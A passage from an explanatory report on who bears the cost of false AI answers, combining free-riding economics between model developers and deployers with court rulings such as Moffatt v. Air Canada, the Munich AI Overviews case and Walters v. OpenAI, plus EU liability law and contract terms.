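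Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort. With these numbers, however, there is a second stable outcome, in which the developer does all the work and reaches 87.5%. The deployer could improve on that only by making a complete effort itself, so it prefers to do nothing.

The order of decisions also matters, because developers usually release a model before deployers decide how much checking to add. If the developer has the higher ratio of value to cost, it may leave errors unfixed because it knows the deployer will fix them. Suppose success is worth $5 million to the developer and $8 million to the deployer, with the same costs as before. If they decided at the same time, the developer would do the work and reach 90%. If the developer decides first and does nothing, the deployer takes the product to 87.5%, and the developer is about $1 million better off.

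Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free riding. If one reviewer working alone misses 10% of errors, but two reviewers each rely on the other and miss 40%, the pair misses 16% even if their misses are independent.

### Paying a thousand times for the same repair

Free riding costs more when many companies build on one model. Suppose a developer could fix a fault for $5 million, and the fix would save each of 1,000 deployers $20,000, or $20 million in all. Each deployer could get the same effect from a verifier for $15,000, or $15 million in all.

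No deployer would pay $5 million to save $20,000, but each would pay $15,000 and come out $5,000 ahead. Together, the deployers would spend $15 million on what the developer could have provided for $5 million, wasting $10 million even though each made a sensible choice.

The developer could recover its costs by charging each deployer $5,000 more, and every deployer would still be better off than with the verifier. But deployers may doubt that the repair works until they see it, and some would wait for others to pay if the developer gave the improved model to everyone. The developer needs to collect at least a quarter of the $20 million that the repair saves. If competition keeps it from raising prices and the repair brings in few new customers, the developer will not fix the fault.

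The timing of contracts can also delay a repair. Once the deployers have paid for a year of verification, fixing the fault saves them almost nothing until they renew. The verifier vendor earns $15 million a year while the fault remains.

With 333 or fewer deployers, separate verifiers cost less in total than repairing the model. That makes them the better choice if both have the same effect, but they rarely do. A repair to the model cannot correct a deployer's outdated price list, while a verifier may catch that error but also flag true claims.

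### The last check and the cheapest repair

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives an engineering argument for concentrating on the last layer. Its example is a program that copies a file between computers. The disk, the memory or the network can corrupt the data. Checks inside the network cannot catch damage that happens outside it, so the receiving program has to check the whole file anyway.

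"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which a network checked data on every link, but a faulty gateway computer swapped bytes while copying them between links. Programmers had trusted the network's checks, and some had to repair damaged files by comparing them with old printouts.

AI products have the same kind of gap. The deployer's software can introduce an error by cutting a caveat or rounding a figure, and even a perfect model cannot prevent that. Only a check on the final output shown to the user can cover every step.

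Saltzer, Reed and Clark still saw value in reliable early layers, which reduce how often the final check fails and the work has to start again. If a file has 1,000 pieces and each arrives damaged 0.1% of the time, only 37% of attempts deliver the file intact, so the program needs 2.7 attempts on average. If only 0.001% of pieces arrive damaged, 99% of attempts succeed.

The comparison is also limited because an AI system's answer is harder to check than a copied file. A computer can check the file almost perfectly by comparing it with a short code calculated from the original. A verifier has no original answer to compare with, and it can miss errors or rely on a page that is wrong. A product with a weaker final check depends more on repairs in earlier layers.

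In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed instead that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In the example with 1,000 deployers, that is the developer. If it had to cover their $20 million in losses, it would spend $5 million to prevent them. If the error came from an old price list, the deployer that owns the list could avoid it most cheaply. Which company should bear the cost therefore depends on where the error arose, and someone has to find that out first.

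Varian reaches a similar result for total effort. In the earlier example, if the developer had to pay the deployer's $10 million loss after a failure, its stake would rise to $14 million and it would choose the best combined outcome, 96.4%. The deployer would do nothing, but its effort wouldn't be needed.

The same rule fails with a weakest link, because a deployer that receives full compensation does equally well whether or not the product works. It therefore has no reason to keep its documents up to date, and a good model cannot make up for outdated documents. Varian's solution is to set a standard of care for each party and require payment only from a party that falls below it. Someone must then decide how much checking is enough, which is difficult when the models change every few months.

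### How responsibility moves along the chain

Engineers do not always see errors as theirs to fix. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought that addressing the questions in responsible-AI guidelines was beyond their power or ability, or not their job. Many believed the work belonged to someone earlier or later in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus link this to modular software, which lets people build on a component without knowing how it works inside or what others will do with it.

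The interviews covered harms in general and did not measure whether this attitude leaves factual errors uncorrected. Still, the free-riding model predicts this attitude when several companies could each make the same repair.

Even a company that accepts responsibility may not be able to see the fault. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) analyses AI services that depend on several companies. It describes an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see what others in the chain are doing. A developer may never see the documents that a deployer adds to a question, and the deployer usually cannot see the model's weights or how the search provider ranks pages. A deployer that wants a supplier to fix an error may therefore need evidence that only the supplier has.

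## How courts, laws and contracts assign responsibility for false answers

Courts can make a company pay for a false answer without establishing which part of the system produced it. They tend to ask who controlled the system and whether anyone believed the answer. Their decisions can therefore give one company a reason to reduce errors without giving its suppliers any reason to do so.

### Deployers and their chatbots

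In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that gave the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

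In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. He treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on the answer and a resulting loss.

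Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show which layer failed, or even whether a language model wrote the answer. The airline still had to pay, which gives deployers a reason to test the finished product against their own policies.

A German court reached a similar result in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Its chatbot had said that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had that qualification. In two other answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

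Aesthetify replied that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. If that is right, the source documents were accurate and the error arose in a later step. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still held Aesthetify responsible, because the company chose to run the chatbot, set its limits and had to answer for its contractor.

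The court treated Aesthetify's fix as evidence that the company could control the chatbot's answers. After receiving a warning letter from the association, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. The company then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. The court reasoned that because these changes had been easy, the company could have made them before launch, when it should have expected patients to ask about qualifications. The judges did not decide whether a company would also be liable for a false answer that a user had provoked with a leading question.

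Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The court found no basis for that assumption. It thought many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer, and that a company whose customers distrusted chatbots would be unlikely to install one.

According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not final as of June, and the losing side could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the Canadian and German decisions together suggest that deployers may be unable to shift blame to a developer or vendor. It adds that neither case involved a major incident or a high-level court. The developer of the underlying model was not a party to either case, so it would be affected only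 if deployers changed supplier or demanded compensation.

### Google's own words in Munich

With AI Overviews, Google supplies the model, the search engine and the page that users see, so it can't shift responsibility to another supplier. In Munich, it defended itself by pointing to the websites it summarizes.

The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) considered a case about Google's AI overviews of two publishing companies. The overviews appeared when someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The overviews also accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and linked them to unrelated firms. The first source listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher, so it did not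 support the claims about them.

German courts had long required operators of ordinary search engines to act only once they knew of an obvious violation, because they couldn't check every page they listed and people could hardly use the internet without search. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, since they organized the material in new words and, above all, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the overviews with those pages without contacting anyone, and users could find the pages without an overview.

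The judges also thought the lenient rule would leave nobody responsible for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. Google would have to remove only obvious violations, and the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is generally liable even if readers could have discovered the error. The overview was a complete answer with no warning that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Pew's data showing that users rarely click the links in AI summaries support the court's view of how people read these answers.

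On 28 May 2026 the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the contested statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Security Management (2026) reports that Google will appeal. In its public response, quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated the argument that people can "dig deeper and verify".

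If the ruling stands, Google has a reason to run a verifier that compares each overview with its sources. Such a check would have caught the invented connection to other firms. It would not catch an overview that repeats a false claim from a source, and it is less clear how the ruling applies there because the court relied mainly on the fact that the sources did not contain the claims. The judges also did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. If the duty begins only with a complaint, Google could meet it by handling complaints faster, without making fewer errors.

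Other German courts have moved in the same direction. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the decisions from Munich, Hamm, Frankfurt and Hamburg as converging, although the courts applied different statutes. That may be premature, because the Munich and Hamm rulings were both open to appeal and the Frankfurt court accepted Google's liability only in principle. It dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

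### When warnings protect the developer

An American court gave much more weight to what the user knew. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. ABA Journal reports that the chatbot had first replied that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, and that it produced the false summary, without the document, only after more requests.

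Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025 on three separate grounds, which the law professor Eric Goldman sets out, with extracts from the order, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. Second, Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and the court refused to treat releasing a model that can make mistakes as negligent in itself. Third, he conceded that he had no actual damages.

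As a public figure, Walters also had to meet the stricter standard of "actual malice", which roughly meant showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. OpenAI's work on reducing hallucinations helped its defense here, because its expert described that work as industry-leading and Walters did not rebut this.

Under the decision, both warnings and technical work therefore help a developer's defense, but warnings cost far less. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this type will fail. He adds that a developer as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it, while smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard.

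The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI because Riehl disproved the accusation within about an hour and a half and never published it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that disclaimers will carry as much weight as people trust AI more and use it at work. A case in which many readers believed a false answer would be a better test. She adds that a claimant in England with the same facts would probably struggle to prove serious harm, since only one person saw the statement and he didn't believe it.

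A later case may provide that test. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court has not yet found Google liable.

California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault. The law leaves courts to divide responsibility among the companies involved.

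### Repairs that came before the rulings

The three companies that lost had all announced or made some change before the decision against them.

| Company | Documented change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot | A year before the decision |
| Aesthetify | Switched off the chatbot, then added the neutral-answer instruction and the word filter | After the warning letter and before the lawsuit |
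| Google | New overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm | After the complaint and before the judgment |

These changes are evidence that complaints can get false answers changed, though the evidence is uncertain for Google. Eight days after the publishers complained, a search still produced a similar overview. Google later attributed the new text to a machine-learning revision, which may have had causes other than the complaint.

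The changes were also narrow. Aesthetify's filter stops the chatbot from calling anyone a specialist, but it doesn't prevent wrong prices or wrong descriptions of treatments. It may also block true answers, because the company had advertised that some of its other current or former doctors were specialists. In this way, the filter works like a model that abstains on a whole subject to avoid one error.

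Small awards give a deployer little reason to do more. Suppose one misled customer in 100 brings a claim like Moffatt's, and each claim costs the company C$812. A wrong answer then costs about C$8 on average, and a general repair for C$100,000 would pay for itself only if it prevented more than 12,000 wrong answers. Legal fees and bad publicity would lower that number, perhaps by a lot.

The German fines are much larger, but they apply to statements the court has prohibited, so a company can avoid most of the risk by blocking those statements. However, the two courts refused to accept a quick fix as sufficient, because neither Google nor Aesthetify had given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements. The Munich court also thought Google's algorithms could produce them again.

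### Lawyers and consultants as the last check

When a professional passes on an AI system's false answer, courts and clients usually hold the professional responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had stood by the cases even after the court questioned whether they existed.

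The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, most often a false citation. The database had passed 500 entries by November 2025. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers. It also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

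Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing documents with citations invented by AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that courts would not have so many examples to cite if fines and embarrassment were enough. But the number of known cases can rise even if sanctions deter some lawyers, because more lawyers are using AI and more opponents are looking for its mistakes. For example, if the number of AI-assisted filings grew from 10,000 to 100,000 while the share with an invented citation fell from 1% to 0.3%, the number of bad filings would triple.

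Lawyers can quickly avoid citing invented cases by looking up each case in a legal database. Finding a real case cited for the wrong rule takes much longer, and commercial legal research tools also produced this error. A lawyer who fears sanctions may therefore check only that every case exists, while the developer pays nothing for either kind of error.

In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 after an academic noticed that some references in its report for the Australian government did not exist. Nobody had paid the academic to check the report, and neither Deloitte's review nor the government's had caught the errors before publication. In the corrected version, the firm removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model.

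### What European legislation covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the companies behind it. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes the product defective, the component's maker can be liable alongside the manufacturer, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A model inside a medical assistant could be such a component. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

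Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not negligence. A court can presume some of these elements when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. This matters for AI products because the supplier often holds the evidence of which layer failed.

The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation. That would exclude Moffatt's airfare, the damage to the Munich publishers' reputation, Walters' claim and the Australian government's fee. The directive would therefore give developers no new reason to prevent most of the kinds of false answers that have reached the courts.

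A patient injured by a wrong drug dose from an AI system might have a claim under the EU's product liability directive, but this is uncertain because the directive's recitals exclude information as such from the definition of a product, giving the content of e-books as an example. Courts will have to decide whether a false answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law still largely governs claims for financial and reputational losses.

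The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties in advance. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, the provider of the system must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

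This division matches what each company can observe, because a developer can measure a model's error rate and a deployer can watch how it performs on real questions. But the accuracy duty doesn't cover most customer-service chatbots and search summaries, because they are not high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

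The Munich court held that, beyond their rights under national law, the publishers could use the Act only to complain to a regulator. But it noted that Google was a "provider" under the Act, which supported its conclusion that Google was responsible for the overviews.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

Contracts tend to shift responsibility for false answers from AI developers to users. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use required users outside Europe to evaluate the accuracy of an answer before using or sharing it. They also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms have likewise stated that business customers should not rely on factual claims in answers without checking them independently.

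These clauses bind the customer who accepts them but can't take away the rights of an outsider such as Walters. The court in his case did, however, treat similar warnings as evidence of how a reader would understand the answer. A deployer's own disclaimer may not protect it either. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-drafted clause would have worked.

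An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. In 2023 and early 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced indemnities for business customers covering claims that a product or its output infringed intellectual property, mainly copyright. They did not cover a customer who lost money because an answer was false. A developer that offers only this kind of indemnity has a contractual reason to stop its model from copying protected work, but not to reduce its factual errors.

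Liability caps further weaken the developer's incentive to fix faults. Suppose a deployer pays $20,000 a year for a model and loses $500,000 because of a fault in it. If the contract limits compensation to one year's fees, the deployer recovers at most 4% of the loss, so it has a strong reason to buy a verifier. The developer may be able to remove the fault more cheaply, but it risks only $20,000 from each such customer.

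A large deployer might persuade a supplier to make a narrower promise, such as a refund if the error rate on an agreed set of questions exceeds a limit. The contract would have to state whether abstentions count as errors, because if they don't, the supplier could meet the target with a model that seldom answers. The parties would also have to test the model with and without the deployer's documents, so that the supplier doesn't owe a refund for errors caused by, for example, the deployer's outdated price list.
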